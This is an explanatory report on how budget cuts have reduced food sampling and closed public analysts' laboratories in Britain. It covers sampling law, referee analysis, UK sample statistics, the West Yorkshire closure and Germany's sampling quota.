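# The decline of public food and medicines testing laboratories under budget pressure

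## What public testing laboratories do and who pays for them

Public food and medicines testing laboratories check products on the market independently of the companies that make or sell them. Some belong to a national government or a local council, and others are private companies that a government has approved for the work. A chemist in such a laboratory might measure how much of the active drug a tablet contains or check whether minced lamb is really lamb, which patients and shoppers can't tell by looking. In Britain, testing of what food contains has shrunk for decades as the public bodies that pay for it, including local councils, have cut their budgets.

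In England, official laboratories are the public or private laboratories that may test samples for the enforcement of food law. The Food Standards Agency, which regulates food in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, designates most of them. The agency says in *Feed and food official laboratories* that it does not own or operate any. Local councils and, at the ports, port health authorities collect most of the samples. Councils must set a sampling policy and programme, but the scope of their sampling varies considerably, according to the agency's *Food sampling in local authorities*.

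### The route of a sample

Suppose a trading standards officer at an English county council suspects a butcher of mixing cheaper beef into minced lamb. Under the *Food Safety Act 1990*, the officer may buy some of the mince or take it. If the officer buys it, the council pays the shop price. The officer must then tell the butcher that a laboratory will analyse the meat.

Under *The Food Safety (Sampling and Qualifications) (England) Regulations 2013*, the officer divides the mince into three parts, seals and labels each, gives one to the butcher, sends one for analysis and keeps the third in case the two sides disagree. The butcher can pay to have the first part tested privately. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Law Code of Practice (England)* (2025), to which councils must have regard, recommends that, where practicable, the officer divide the sample on the premises and let the owner choose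 which part the council keeps. Division is not always possible. For instance, an officer who wants to know whether meat has previously been frozen cannot store a spare part, so sends the whole sample to the laboratory.

Every handover of a sample needs a record because the test result may be used in court. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Law Practice Guidance (England)* (2025) advises councils to note who held the sample, when they moved it and who received it, and laboratories to record everyone who handled it there. Any of those people might have to testify. The council pays for delivery of the sample.

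At the laboratory, a public analyst takes charge of the sample. A council appoints the analyst, a chemist who holds the Mastership in Chemical Analysis, to certify the results of chemical and compositional tests on food. The test methods must be accredited, which means an independent body has confirmed that the laboratory is competent to perform each one, usually under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. Other staff may do the bench work, but the analyst signs the certificate. In court, the certificate is sufficient evidence of the facts in it unless the other side calls the analyst as a witness.

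The council pays for the test as well. The Act obliges it to appoint at least one public analyst and pay the analyst whatever fee the two agree. The Food Standards Agency's *Public Analyst Official Laboratory System* (2022), a paper for the agency's board, explains that in practice councils put the appointment out to tender and then buy tests sample by sample. Councils in England and Wales that answered a survey in February 2022 usually paid £150 to £200 for a meat species test and £100 to £150 for an allergen test, before tax and delivery. There were only 36 responses, some covering several councils, so these prices are a rough guide.

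If the certificate shows beef, the council decides what to do. It may settle for a warning. If it finds that the butcher bought the mince ready-mixed, under the Code it should inform the manufacturer as soon as possible. If it prosecutes, it does so at its own expense, though it can ask the court to make a convicted seller pay its costs. Under the Act as passed in 1990, prosecutors had to start a case within one year of discovering an offence and within three years of the offence itself. Magistrates could fine an offender up to £20,000 for the main food offences, and a higher court could imprison an offender for up to two years.

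### Why the tester must be independent of the seller

A document that can be enough on its own to convict a trader should be written by someone with nothing to gain from the result. The Act therefore bars anyone engaged, directly or indirectly, in a food business in an area from acting as that area's public analyst. The 2013 Regulations also bar the owners, directors and employees of a food business from testing a sample that they know came from it. Even if a company's own tests are sound, the company chooses which batches to test and whether to disclose a bad result, so a regulator relying on those tests would have to trust the company on both choices.

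The rules also protect the seller. A council that suspects a butcher is not neutral, so the sample is split three ways, and the butcher has a right to a copy of the certificate and to a second expert opinion.

Public analysts' laboratories can be privately owned. Of the five in England and Wales in 2022, two were private companies. The law does not make the analyst independent of the council, which decides how many samples to send and which tests to buy. The Code requires each council to have access to adequate laboratory capacity, but nobody has settled what would be adequate. The Food Standards Agency told its board that there was no way to work out an ideal number of samples.

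The arrangement goes back to Victorian attempts to stop traders adulterating food (bulking it out or disguising it with cheaper or harmful substances). Braybrook (2025) outlines the history in *The Government Chemist*. Parliament passed the first Adulteration Act in 1860 but did not define adulteration, and in 1872 it amended the law to provide for public analysts. In 1874 a parliamentary select committee proposed that the chemical officers of Somerset House, a government building in London, act as a central referee. The Sale of Food and Drugs Act followed in 1875, and the government's laboratory has acted as referee ever since.

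### Chemistry, microbiology and reference laboratories

Public analysts test food for its composition, chemical contaminants and the accuracy of its label. The law calls this chemical work "analysis" and microbiological work "examination", which a food examiner certifies. Most examination takes place in national public health laboratories, which the UK Health Security Agency runs in England and Public Health Wales runs in Wales; Northern Ireland has its own Public Health Laboratory. Some public analysts' laboratories, including Hampshire's and Lancashire's, also have food examiners.

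Officers do not have to split a microbiological sample into three, because bacteria spread unevenly through food and may die off or multiply in storage. A referee therefore has no comparable spare part to test later.

Chemical testing may also be the broader job. In the Food Standards Agency's *Post Implementation Review of the Food Safety (Sampling and Qualifications) (England) Regulations* (2025), one consultation respondent argued that food chemistry takes far more techniques than microbiology, and that chemical analysts must apply many regulations, including labelling rules, while microbiology examiners compare their results with a single set of guidelines. This is one person's view, and other respondents disagreed about what should follow from it. If it is right, a chemical laboratory has to keep many methods and instruments ready before any samples arrive, while relying mainly on orders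 from councils.

Both kinds of laboratory need someone to check their accuracy. The government designates a National Reference Laboratory to develop methods, check quality and support official laboratories in one field of testing. It uses proficiency tests, in which several laboratories analyse the same material and the organiser compares their results. The UK Health Security Agency has this role for food microbiology, according to its *Summary of National Reference Laboratory activities for April 2025 to March 2026* (2025). Reference laboratories do not commonly test councils' samples. In 2022 their complex analyses often cost more than a public analyst's laboratory could afford, so the reference laboratories had capacity that the rest of the system could not use.

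### The Government Chemist as referee

If the butcher disputes the certificate and the council intends to use it in court, the council's officer may send the stored third part of the mince to the Government Chemist, a publicly funded office, which analyses it as referee. The officer must send it if a court orders it. The butcher can also request this, but the officer may then ask for a contribution to the cost and refuse to send the sample if the butcher will not pay.

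LGC, a company, houses both the office of the Government Chemist and the national laboratory for chemical and biological measurement. After a complaint that LGC was falsely presenting itself as a public authority, the Information Commissioner's Office decided in *LGC Group* (2026) that the Government Chemist is a public authority under freedom of information law but that LGC, which supplies the supporting infrastructure, is not.

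Referee analysis is slower and more thorough than routine testing. Under a typical plan in the Government Chemist's guidance, chemists test the sample three times on each of three days, alongside blank material and blank material with a known amount of the substance added. Statisticians then estimate how far the result might be from the true value, which can decide a case. In 2024 the referee found 0.021 milligrams of the pesticide acephate per kilogram of frozen okra, against a limit of 0.01. Allowing for uncertainty, the true figure lay between 0.013 and 0.030, so even the lowest plausible value was over the limit. *Government Chemist Review 2024* (Government Chemist, 2025) describes other disputes that ended differently. In a sample of basmati rice, the level of the disputed pesticide was too low for the referee to report. The referee did not test the passion fruit in another case, because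 the official laboratory found a mistake in its own calculation and changed its result for a different pesticide from 0.08 milligrams per kilogram to "not detected". Because public laboratories make errors, traders who could lose a consignment need somewhere to appeal.

A referee analysis usually costs the person who requests it £250 plus VAT, and public money covers most of the rest. A trader with evidence against a public analyst's finding, such as a certificate issued before export, can instead request a second expert opinion. The Government Chemist's *Submit a second expert opinion sample* lists the usual charge for this as £1,500 plus VAT. The guidance for both services puts the charge at typically 5 per cent of the full cost, which would make the full cost about £5,000 for a referee case and £30,000 for a second opinion. The laboratory work looks much the same in each, so the percentage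 is unlikely to be correct for both.

### Medicines

Separate public laboratories, called official medicines control laboratories, test medicines for regulators independently of manufacturers. They check whether products on the market match their approved specification, for example in strength and purity, and they test some products, above all vaccines, batch by batch before the manufacturer may sell them. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency does this work. Unlike a batch of butcher's mince, a medicine normally needs a licence before it goes on sale, so the regulator deals with a known company for every licensed product and can charge it.

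### Capacity, capability and two kinds of sample

Capacity is how many samples a laboratory system can test in a given time. Capability is which kinds of test it can perform to the required standard. If the laboratories able to identify meat species can together handle 100 samples a week and a scandal brings in 1,000, they lack capacity, and in particular surge capacity, the extra testing that a system can supply quickly in an emergency. In 2022 the problem with testing for genetically modified food was capability, which longer hours in the existing laboratories would not have fixed. The Government Chemist's survey of the five public analysts' laboratories in England and Wales showed that no official laboratory in Great Britain could do the tests, and every sample went to the European Union.

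The butcher's mince was an enforcement sample, which the officer took under formal legal procedure so that the council could use the result in court. A surveillance sample is used to find out what is on the market, not to prosecute. Since 2020 the Food Standards Agency has run a yearly surveillance programme, sampling food from shops to test hypotheses about where problems may lie. The Code's rules on formal sampling do not apply to food that a council submits for surveillance alone. This makes the work simpler, but a council that gets a bad result will normally want a fresh, formal sample before it goes to court. Neither kind of sample gives a fair estimate of how much food on sale is defective, because officers with a suspicion look where they expect trouble, and the agency also uses intelligence to decide what to sample.

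### Three sources of money

Public analysts' laboratories get their main income from per-sample fees, most of which councils pay. In 2022 the Food Standards Agency gave these laboratories no direct funding to keep a full range of tests available, though it bought some surveillance tests. A laboratory funded this way earns nothing from a test that nobody orders, even one the country would urgently need in an emergency. People who have bought suspect food may also send it to the public analyst, who can require a fee in advance.

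Government grants can pay to keep laboratories ready to test. The agency secured £2.1 million a year for 2022 to 2025, partly to help laboratories with equipment, staff and accreditation. Central government also funds the National Reference Laboratories for food and the Government Chemist. This funding does not depend on the number of samples, but it lasts only as long as the spending settlement that provides it.

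Charges on industry matter mostly at the border, where the Code requires authorities to collect fees for checks on certain imported foods of non-animal origin, such as high-risk nuts. Those fees can cover laboratory analysis. Inland, a shop does not pay for the council's test when an officer samples its food, unless a court later orders it to pay costs. The £150 to £200 for testing the butcher's mince therefore comes out of the council's budget.

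## How far food testing has shrunk in Britain

Councils in Great Britain took about half as many food samples in 2023/24 as they had ten years earlier. Before the pandemic, most of the loss was in chemical and compositional testing, which public analysts carry out. Many of the analysts' laboratories have also closed, and the UK had fewer than half as many in 2021 as in 2010, although the counts over the years did not all include the same things. The number of microbiology laboratories has held steady.

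### Samples of every kind

The best long-run figures on food sampling come from councils' own returns. The table gives the yearly totals from *Our Food 2024*, a Food Standards Agency review of food standards across the UK. The totals cover safety, standards and authenticity, so they mix microbiology with chemistry. They also include samples that councils took with money from the national food agencies.

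| Financial year | England | Wales | Scotland | Northern Ireland | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | 47,284 | 8,736 | 9,094 | 8,334 | 73,448 |
| 2014/15 | 42,070 | 6,676 | 9,289 | 7,881 | 65,916 |
| 2015/16 | 42,863 | 5,484 | 8,643 | 8,333 | 65,323 |
| 2016/17 | 36,622 | 4,781 | 7,832 | 8,909 | 58,144 |
| 2017/18 | 31,413 | 5,104 | 7,637 | 8,693 | 52,847 |
| 2018/19 | 29,998 | 4,698 | 6,313 | 9,072 | 50,081 |
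| 2019/20 | 31,125 | 4,385 | 5,855 | 8,516 | 49,881 |
| 2020/21 | 8,764 | 324 | 1,483 | 4,374 | 14,945 |
| 2021/22 | 19,519 | 1,043 | 2,438 | 9,202 | 32,202 |
| 2022/23 | 28,682 | 3,137 | 3,435 | 8,325 | 43,579 |
| 2023/24 | 26,297 | 3,550 | 3,713 | 8,064 | 41,624 |

The UK total fell every year up to 2019/20, so the decline was well under way before Covid-19. Over the full ten years, samples fell by 44 per cent in England and by 59 per cent in both Wales and Scotland. Starting from 2013/14 makes the fall look somewhat larger, because the agency's national programme to support council sampling cost the most that year. Starting a year later reduces the UK fall from 43 to 37 per cent.

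Northern Ireland is the exception, as its councils took almost as many samples in 2023/24 as in 2013/14. In 2023/24 they took nearly a fifth of the UK total, with under 3 per cent of the UK's population. The Food Standards Agency suggests that different funding and the yearly sampling plans that district councils draw up with the laboratories may partly explain this. These samples bring little work to laboratories in Britain, however. Northern Ireland has no public analysts' laboratory, and the agency told its board in 2022 that post-Brexit rules prevented councils there from sending samples to Great Britain, so most of the testing took place in the EU.

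The pandemic cut the UK sample total by 70 per cent in one year. Wales produced 324 samples in 2020/21. Jane White, then president of the Association of Public Analysts, told a conference in 2021 that council officers were still visiting businesses but checking Covid rules instead of taking food samples. Some laboratories furloughed staff but still had to keep training up to date without income from samples, according to Food Safety News' *Impact of COVID-19 and Brexit on public analysts and food safety testing*. Sampling had partly recovered by 2022/23 and then fell again. Any percentage fall measured up to 2020/21 therefore reflects the pandemic as well as the longer decline.

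### Chemical and compositional samples

Chemical testing shrank much faster than the total. The Food Standards Agency groups samples for chemical, compositional and authenticity tests together as "non-microbiological". In England, Wales and Northern Ireland these fell by 64 per cent, from 28,865 in 2013/14 to 10,398 in 2019, according to the agency's *Update on GB Official Laboratories Capability Building* (2023). The unit is not quite certain, because the text refers to samples but the chart heading refers to analyses, and one sample may need several.

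Chemical samples account for nearly all of the decline before the pandemic. Councils in the same three nations took 64,354 samples of all kinds in 2013/14 and about 44,000 in 2019/20, a fall of roughly 20,300, of which chemical samples made up about 18,500. The remaining samples, which should be mostly microbiological, fell from about 35,500 to 33,600, or 5 per cent. This breakdown is rough because it combines two sets of figures and assumes that both count samples, but it is consistent with the agency's remark that microbiological sampling stayed more constant.

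In 2022 the Food Standards Agency told its board that enforcement samples in England had fallen by 71.7 per cent between 2014 and 2019. This is compatible with the 64 per cent figure, which covers nearly the same years but includes Northern Ireland, where sampling held up.

The agency also reported that non-microbiological enforcement samples had fallen by an average of 79.1 per cent across England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 2016. This figure is probably mislabelled. According to the councils' returns, the three nations together took 13,462 samples of every kind in 2020/21, exactly 79.1 per cent fewer than in 2013/14, and the caption to the agency's chart gives the period as 2014 to 2021. If the number came from those returns, it includes microbiology, starts before 2016 and ends in the worst year of the pandemic. The 64 per cent figure is a safer measure of how far chemical testing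 had shrunk.

The agency told its board that many councils now took few or no enforcement samples. Among chemical samples, it said, the cuts had fallen most heavily on "proactive" sampling, which is meant to uncover unknown problems. An officer who already suspects a butcher of mixing beef into lamb mince may still buy some for testing, but is less likely to test mince from a butcher nobody suspects.

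Non-microbiological sampling had stopped falling by September 2023. The Food Standards Agency reported that it had been stable since 2019, apart from the pandemic year, though at little more than a third of its former level. The agency's own yearly retail survey covered 845 products in 2025/26, up from 445 the year before. Each of the survey's targeted samples may reveal more than a routine one, but 845 is less than 5 per cent of the roughly 18,500 chemical samples a year that councils stopped taking.

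### Laboratories

Laboratories are harder to count than samples, partly because the government did not always keep track of the public analysts who ran them. In March 1999 the MP Martyn Jones asked how many public analysts and public analysts' laboratories there had been in each year since 1989. The minister, Jeff Rooker, replied that the government held no central list of public analysts (Hansard, 1999). The UK did have to send the European Commission a list of accredited food control laboratories, and Rooker referred Jones to a copy in the House of Commons library without giving a total.

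Several of the published counts therefore come from people in the testing business or the press. Duncan Campbell, a recent president of the Association of Public Analysts, supplied the figures in The Independent's *Cuts in food safety checks mean that horsemeat scandal could happen again* (early 2013). An older figure comes from *We should do more to combat food fraud* (2013), which the chief scientist of a commercial laboratory company wrote for SCI, a society of industrial chemists. Both men were arguing for more testing, and their profession or industry stood to gain from it, but the agency's own figures also fall steeply.

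| Year | Area covered | Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | Apparently the UK without Scotland | SCI | Public analysts' laboratories | 40 |
| 2000 | "Britain" | Campbell, in The Independent | Public analysts' laboratories | 31 |
| 2010 | UK | Food Safety News | Official control laboratories | 20 |
| Early 2013 | "Britain" | Campbell, in The Independent | Public analysts' laboratories | 17 |
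| April 2013 | UK without Scotland | SCI | Public analysts' laboratories | 17, one about to close |
| 2013 | England and Wales | Food Standards Agency | Public analysts' official laboratories | 9 |
| 2021 | UK | Food Safety News | Official control laboratories | 9 |
| 2022 | England and Wales | Food Standards Agency | Public analysts' official laboratories | 5 |
| 2025 | England and Wales | Food Standards Agency | Official laboratories in its retail survey | 5 |

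The recent counts agree. The UK had nine laboratories in 2021, with four in England, four in Scotland and one in Wales, which matches the agency's count of five for England and Wales. Food Safety News quotes White as giving higher numbers in a talk that year, "12 labs in England, seven in Scotland and four public analysts in Wales". White was probably counting analysts throughout, because the next sentence of the talk compares these numbers with 37 public analysts ten years earlier.

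Differences in the area covered cannot fully explain why the agency counted nine laboratories in 2013 when the other sources counted 17. SCI's article leaves Scotland out of the 17. But if Scotland had four laboratories then, as it did in 2021, the UK would have had 21, one more than in 2010, even though laboratories were closing. The 17 more likely included Scotland, as Campbell's "Britain" suggests. That would leave about 13 in the rest of the UK, still about four more than the agency counted. No published source settles the matter, but some laboratories may have closed later in 2013, or the agency may have counted a company with several sites as one laboratory.

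How much council work the surviving laboratories lost depends on how many laboratories there were in 2013. If there were nine, councils sent each one an average of about 3,200 chemical samples a year, and the five that remained after 2019 received about 2,100 each. Their council work would have fallen by a third even though four other laboratories had closed. If there were 13, the starting average was about 2,200, and the number of laboratories fell roughly in proportion to the number of samples. Both comparisons are approximate because the sample figures include Northern Ireland.

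Council laboratories accounted for all of the net loss in the agency's count. In 2013 councils owned seven of the nine laboratories and companies owned two. By 2022 councils owned three, companies still owned two, and one private supplier did most of the testing in England and Wales. The Food Standards Agency reported in September 2023 that no public analysts' laboratory had closed since 2019, and credited its own support for this.

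All five laboratories worked on the Food Standards Agency's retail survey of products bought between July and October 2025. The council laboratories are Hampshire Scientific Service, Kent Scientific Services and Lancashire County Scientific Services. The private ones are Minton, Treharne and Davies Ltd and Public Analyst Scientific Services.

The five laboratories may still be able to test all the samples they receive. In 2022 the Food Standards Agency judged that capacity and capability were sufficient in most areas of testing, but it was comparing them with demand at the time, which had also collapsed. The agency also warned that the closures had reduced its ability to scale up testing in an incident.

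### Microbiology laboratories

Laboratories that test food for bacteria have not closed in the same way. In 2023 the UK Health Security Agency surveyed 14 official microbiology laboratories across the UK and found that the number had been stable since 2016, according to Food Safety News' *UK lab audit shows testing capacity gaps*. But the number of food examiners at these laboratories fell from 55 to 39 between 2013 and 2023. The laboratories' workloads range from no official samples a year to 6,400.

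Eleven of the 14 laboratories have no public analysts, so they could not certify chemical results for a council that had lost its usual laboratory, even if they had spare capacity.

### The position in 2025/26

Hygiene sampling, which relies heavily on microbiology, has also declined recently. Barnhouse (2026) told the Food Standards Agency's board in *Local authority performance update* that hygiene samples in England, Wales and Northern Ireland fell by 14 per cent in 2024/25 and rose by 1.9 per cent in 2025/26. They remain about 12 per cent below their 2023/24 level. In the latest return, 47 councils, all in England, reported taking no hygiene samples, compared with 65 a year earlier.

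Barnhouse's earlier *Local Authority Performance Update* (March 2026) reports that some councils blamed a lack of staff or money, and others said laboratory closures had affected them. It does not name the laboratories, but all five public analysts' laboratories took part in the 2025 retail survey, so the closures may have been temporary or involved microbiology laboratories.

Councils across the UK took 4.5 per cent fewer samples in 2023/24, although the Government Chemist referred to an increase in the foreword to the review of 2024. The Government Chemist may have meant the recovery since the pandemic, or that year's rises of 13 per cent in Wales and 8 per cent in Scotland.

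Councils have kept up other kinds of enforcement. The government publishes a yearly report on official controls for food, animal health and plant health in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland reports separately to the European Commission (Defra, *Multi-Annual National Control Plan (MANCP)*, 2025). The report for 2025 came out late in 2026. Drawing on it, Whitworth (2026) reported in *UK report reveals enforcement and control trends* that written warnings in England rose from 81,300 to 86,741 in the year to April 2026, while formal hygiene enforcement actions fell from 3,037 to 2,900. For England, Wales and Northern Ireland together, Barnhouse reported that formal hygiene actions rose by 1.6 per cent to their highest level in more than ten years. Councils attributed this partly to illegal imports and to pest infestations, which officers can spot without a laboratory.

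The agency has no reliable national figure for chemical testing in 2025/26. Councils in England and Northern Ireland have just moved to a new system for reporting food standards work, which covers composition and labelling. Of some 150 councils, 38 per cent could not send the detailed records the agency wanted. Almost all the returns from the rest failed the agency's automatic checks, with faults such as missing fields, unsupported file formats and wrong inspection dates. Barnhouse could give the board food standards figures only for Wales, where three councils reported taking no food standards samples.

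## How council budget cuts close laboratories

A public analysts' laboratory costs almost the same to run whether it receives 2,000 samples a year or 6,000, because it still has to pay its chemists, maintain its instruments and keep its accreditation. But most of its income comes from the fees councils pay for each sample. When councils have less to spend, they send fewer samples, and the laboratory loses income without saving much. It can raise its prices or look for private customers. If neither works, its owner will probably close it.

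### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose several councils share a laboratory and give it a budget B each year. The money must cover fixed costs F and a further cost v, for chemicals and the like, for every sample. The number of samples the laboratory can test is then

(B − F) / v

If the budget B is £900,000, fixed costs F are £600,000 and the cost per sample v is £50, the laboratory has £300,000 left after its fixed costs and can test 6,000 samples. If the councils cut the budget by 20 per cent, to £720,000, only £120,000 is left, which pays for 2,400 samples. Testing falls by 60 per cent because the whole cut comes out of the third of the budget that paid for samples. If the councils cut the budget by a third, the laboratory could keep its staff and instruments but would have no money to test samples.

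In practice councils usually buy tests sample by sample instead of paying a lump sum, so a budget cut first leaves the laboratory with a deficit. At 6,000 samples the laboratory breaks even by charging £150 each. With only £720,000 to spend, the councils buy 4,800 tests at that price. Those tests cost the laboratory £840,000, so it loses £120,000 a year. A price of £175 would cover its costs if the councils still sent 4,800 samples, but on a fixed budget they would send only about 4,100, and the laboratory would still lose about £86,000. Income and costs balance only at £300 a sample and 2,400 samples, the same result as the formula gives. Few laboratories could raise their prices that far, because councils put this work out to tender and a competitor still charging £150 would win the contract well before the price doubled.

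Income from other sources reduces the effect of a cut. Suppose the laboratory also earns £150,000 a year from private customers, after paying the extra cost of serving them. It can then test 9,000 council samples before the cut and 5,400 after it, a fall of 40 per cent instead of 60. A government subsidy of £150,000 would have the same effect. If outside money covered all the fixed costs, samples would fall by 20 per cent, the same percentage as the councils' budget.

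The formula probably overstates the fall over several years, because a laboratory can eventually reduce its fixed costs by leaving posts empty or not replacing an instrument. It then needs fewer samples to break even, though it may no longer be able to do every test it once did.

### Why councils cut sampling first

Sampling can also fall faster than budgets because councils choose to cut it. In 2020 the Food Standards Agency published interviews with 17 council food leads in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and four senior laboratory scientists. Most of the food leads thought sampling was the part of their budget most likely to be cut. Their councils often gave it low priority, and they believed the agency cared more about inspection targets. Cancelling tests is also easier than dismissing an officer, and many food leads preferred to keep staff who could carry out inspections.

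Councils had little sampling money to cut in the first place. Where they had a separate sampling budget, it ranged from £10,000 to £75,000 a year, and the agency had mostly picked councils that sampled more than others. At 2022 prices of £150 to £200 each, £10,000 buys 50 to 67 meat species tests, before tax and delivery.

The food leads said that staff time cost more than the laboratory's fee. An officer has to travel to the shop, take the sample, pack and label it, deal with the courier and then follow up the result with the business. Public Health England, which then ran the microbiology laboratories in England, gave councils credits that covered the cost of hygiene tests, but many councils did not use them all, mainly because they had too few officers to take the samples. Chemical testing might therefore recover only partly even if central government paid for every test.

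### Testing the chain against the national figures

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, estimated in *Ensuring food safety and standards* (2019) that English councils' spending on food hygiene fell by 19 per cent between 2012/13 and 2017/18, from £125 million to £101 million. It attributed the fall to pressure on council funding and growing demand for other services. Sampling fell by 34 per cent over the same five years, and 16 English councils took no samples in 2017/18.

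Sampling therefore fell nearly twice as fast as hygiene spending, which is consistent with the worked example. The match is loose, because the spending figure is for hygiene and public analysts depend mainly on food standards work. Staffing figures are better evidence on food standards. Relative to the number of food businesses, councils lost an estimated 45 per cent of their food standards staff and 13 per cent of their hygiene staff. Over five years, the share of due food standards checks that councils carried out fell from 43 to 37 per cent, while the share for hygiene rose from 82 to 86 per cent. Councils seem to have protected hygiene at the expense of the work that supplies public analysts with samples.

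Emily Miles, the Food Standards Agency's chief executive, told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019) that England had only 272 officers left working on food standards, compared with about 1,600 on food safety. The 272 amounted to roughly two for each council with food standards duties. Miles had less confidence in the standards system than in the hygiene one.

The auditors' findings support the claims that budget cuts reduced council staff and that staff losses reduced sampling, but they do not establish that reduced sampling closed laboratories. The Food Standards Agency made that connection in 2022, when it told its board that falling council sampling had reduced income and investment and led to multiple closures. Central government paid for microbiology laboratories, and their number held steady, which also supports the connection. Funding may not be the whole explanation,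 since councils would probably have prioritised food poisoning over mislabelling anyway.

The pressure on trading standards teams, which do most food standards work in county areas, has continued. Lepone (2025), in *Trading standards teams struggle due to inadequate funding*, reported on freedom of information requests by the consumer group Which? for 2023/24. Nineteen councils had failed to carry out standard inspections of businesses for lack of money and staff, and 45 had no proactive surveillance. Another 24 had given less priority to checking weights and measures. Heather Kidd of the Local Government Association, which represents councils, blamed continuing budget constraints, made worse by an ageing workforce and a shortage of recruits. The councils' answers cover all trading standards work, from scams to counterfeit goods, and give no separate figure for food. However, some councils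 gave similar reasons for taking few hygiene samples in Barnhouse's update of March 2026.

### The West Yorkshire closure

West Yorkshire Analytical Services tested food for Bradford, Calderdale, Kirklees, Leeds and Wakefield councils. A joint committee of their councillors ran it, along with archives, archaeology, trading standards and other shared services. Duncan Campbell, the laboratory's lead public analyst, had given The Independent its counts of laboratories.

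In October 2013 Campbell told the Elliott Review, the government's inquiry into food supply after the horsemeat scandal, that the laboratory had to finance itself (Defra, *Note of meeting with Duncan Campbell*, 2013). Its main customer was the county's trading standards service, and it had other contracts from Derbyshire to the Tees. Campbell complained that nobody paid laboratories to maintain the ability to run tests that were not in demand. He expected more council-owned laboratories to close in the next two or three years, each because of a local decision that took no account of the national position.

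By 2017 the joint committee was trying to replace public money with private money. In a business case for a new trading company, West Yorkshire Joint Services said that public bodies had been cutting the work they commissioned, gradually at first and then much faster. The company would sell materials testing, calibration and archaeology to private customers. It would not include the analytical service at first, because most of that service's work still came from the public sector. The materials testing service, which tested fabrics and protective clothing for manufacturers, took in about £612,000 in 2016/17 and spent £506,000, while the analytical service was heading for a loss about the size of that surplus.

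The analytical service did look for other work. West Yorkshire Joint Services' *Our Annual Report 2016-17* recorded that the service had begun to monitor workers' exposure to dust and other hazardous materials. But Campbell later said that private business could not grow fast enough to replace what councils had stopped spending. The number of samples taken in West Yorkshire had fallen to a third of its level ten years earlier.

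FoodNavigator's *Public Analyst function to end at West Yorkshire lab* describes the closure of the laboratory's public analyst service. In autumn 2017 the councillors on the committee, worried about a service that was supposed to break even, asked for a review of whether to keep the laboratory as it was, close part of it or close it all. By then managers were projecting a loss of more than £100,000 a year and expected it to grow. In December the councillors leaned towards partial closure and asked for a formal consultation with staff and unions. They confirmed the decision in January 2018. The public analyst service stopped accepting samples at the end of February and was to close by 31 March, with the loss of six posts. The rest of the laboratory kept its environmental and toxicology work. It could still test food for companies, or informally for councils, but no longer as an official laboratory.

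Susan Betteridge, the director of West Yorkshire Joint Services, said the deficit was destabilising the committee's other public services. The councillors had also concluded that other laboratories could test the county's samples to a satisfactory standard. Closing the laboratory was a reasonable decision for five councils with shrinking budgets, but no one involved was responsible for asking whether the country could spare another laboratory. "Laboratories close but there isn't a plan," said Campbell, who listed earlier closures in Staffordshire, Taunton, Durham, Leicester, Liverpool and Cardiff.

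Staffordshire's laboratory, which opened in 1929 and employed 16 people, closed a month before West Yorkshire's. Process Engineering's *Reduced demand prompts closure of Staffordshire’s council-run laboratory* (2017) reported that it had an estimated deficit of £108,000 a year and had last made a surplus three years earlier. The county council said it could buy the same services from others without the cost of running a laboratory. In FoodNavigator's *Council blames ‘changing landscape’ for lab closure* (2017), the councillor responsible, Gill Heath, attributed the fall in demand to public bodies sharing test results and duplicating less of each other's work.

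Some of the decline may well have been in duplicated work, but officers in West Yorkshire were still finding many problems. Between April and December 2017, 47 per cent of the enforcement samples that the laboratory tested for the county were unsatisfactory. Campbell, who had an obvious interest in more testing, attributed this to well-aimed sampling rather than unusually bad food. He thought that proper programmes in Manchester, Birmingham, Bristol or London would produce similar rates.

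Closing a laboratory may also lead its council to sample less. Campbell told the Elliott Review in 2013 that councils which closed their own laboratories then spent substantially less on food standards testing. He gave no figures, but the worked example suggests a reason. A council that owns the laboratory saves only £50 by cancelling a sample, because it must still pay the fixed costs. Once it buys tests elsewhere, cancelling one saves the full £150, so cutting sampling becomes more tempting.

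After the West Yorkshire closure, English councils could appoint a public analyst from four council laboratories (Hampshire, Kent, Lancashire and Worcestershire) or one private company. Campbell wondered aloud whether another two council laboratories would be gone in a couple of years. One of them, Worcestershire's, was gone by 2022.

### No minimum number of samples in the UK

Every council must appoint a public analyst, but neither the Food Safety Act nor the accompanying regulations and code of practice appear to set how many samples the council must send. A council could therefore send its analyst nothing for a year and apparently still comply with the Act. Miles told the Public Accounts Committee that the agency had until then let councils decide how much to sample based on their own view of the risk.

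A few of the councils that the Food Standards Agency interviewed had no sampling policy, although they knew the code required one. Most of those with a sampling programme set no target for the number of samples. They said that too much could change during the year. For example, an outbreak might take officers away, or more expensive tests might be needed. Some also feared that officers would take unnecessary samples just to meet a target.

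Little happens to a council that takes no samples. Miles called a lack of sampling "a bit of a red flag" that would lead the agency to examine the council's other results. If a council kept failing, the Act would allow another council to take over its food work, but the agency wanted to avoid using that power. Campbell complained that the agency did not seem to punish councils for sampling little or nothing. He had also learned from a parliamentary answer that Birmingham, one of the largest councils in the country, spent none of its own money on food sampling in 2012.

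### Germany's five samples per thousand people

Germany does set a sampling quota. Its states, which are responsible for food control, must in principle take five food samples a year for every 1,000 inhabitants, plus half a sample of products such as cosmetics and tobacco. BLC and LChG's *Probenzahl nach AVV RÜb im Fokus* (2024), a position paper by two associations of food chemists, traces the quota to a government circular of 1934. The upper house of parliament adopted the figure in 1992, and it has been part of a national administrative regulation since 2004.

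The states used to meet the sampling target, or came close, but then fell behind. The main source is *Gemeinsam für den Verbraucherschutz in Deutschland* (2025), a paper by the Berufsverbände der amtlichen Lebensmittelüberwachung, professional associations of people who work in official food control. The paper reports that the states took 100 per cent of the required samples in 2002 and 87 per cent in 2019. The 2002 figure looks slightly too high. The paper gives that year's target as 399,000, but five samples per 1,000 people in a population of 82.5 million comes to 412,500. If the states took 399,000 samples, they reached about 97 per cent of the target. The 2019 calculation is correct, and 87 per cent of the 416,000 required samples is about 362,000.

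No one can say whether Germany now meets the target, because since 2020 the states have reported the number of examinations instead of samples, in line with EU rules, and one sample may go through several examinations. The associations blame the earlier shortfall on a lack of staff to take samples and on the growing effort each sample requires. They have an interest in both explanations because they are asking for more money, but British councils also told the Food Standards Agency that they were short of officers.

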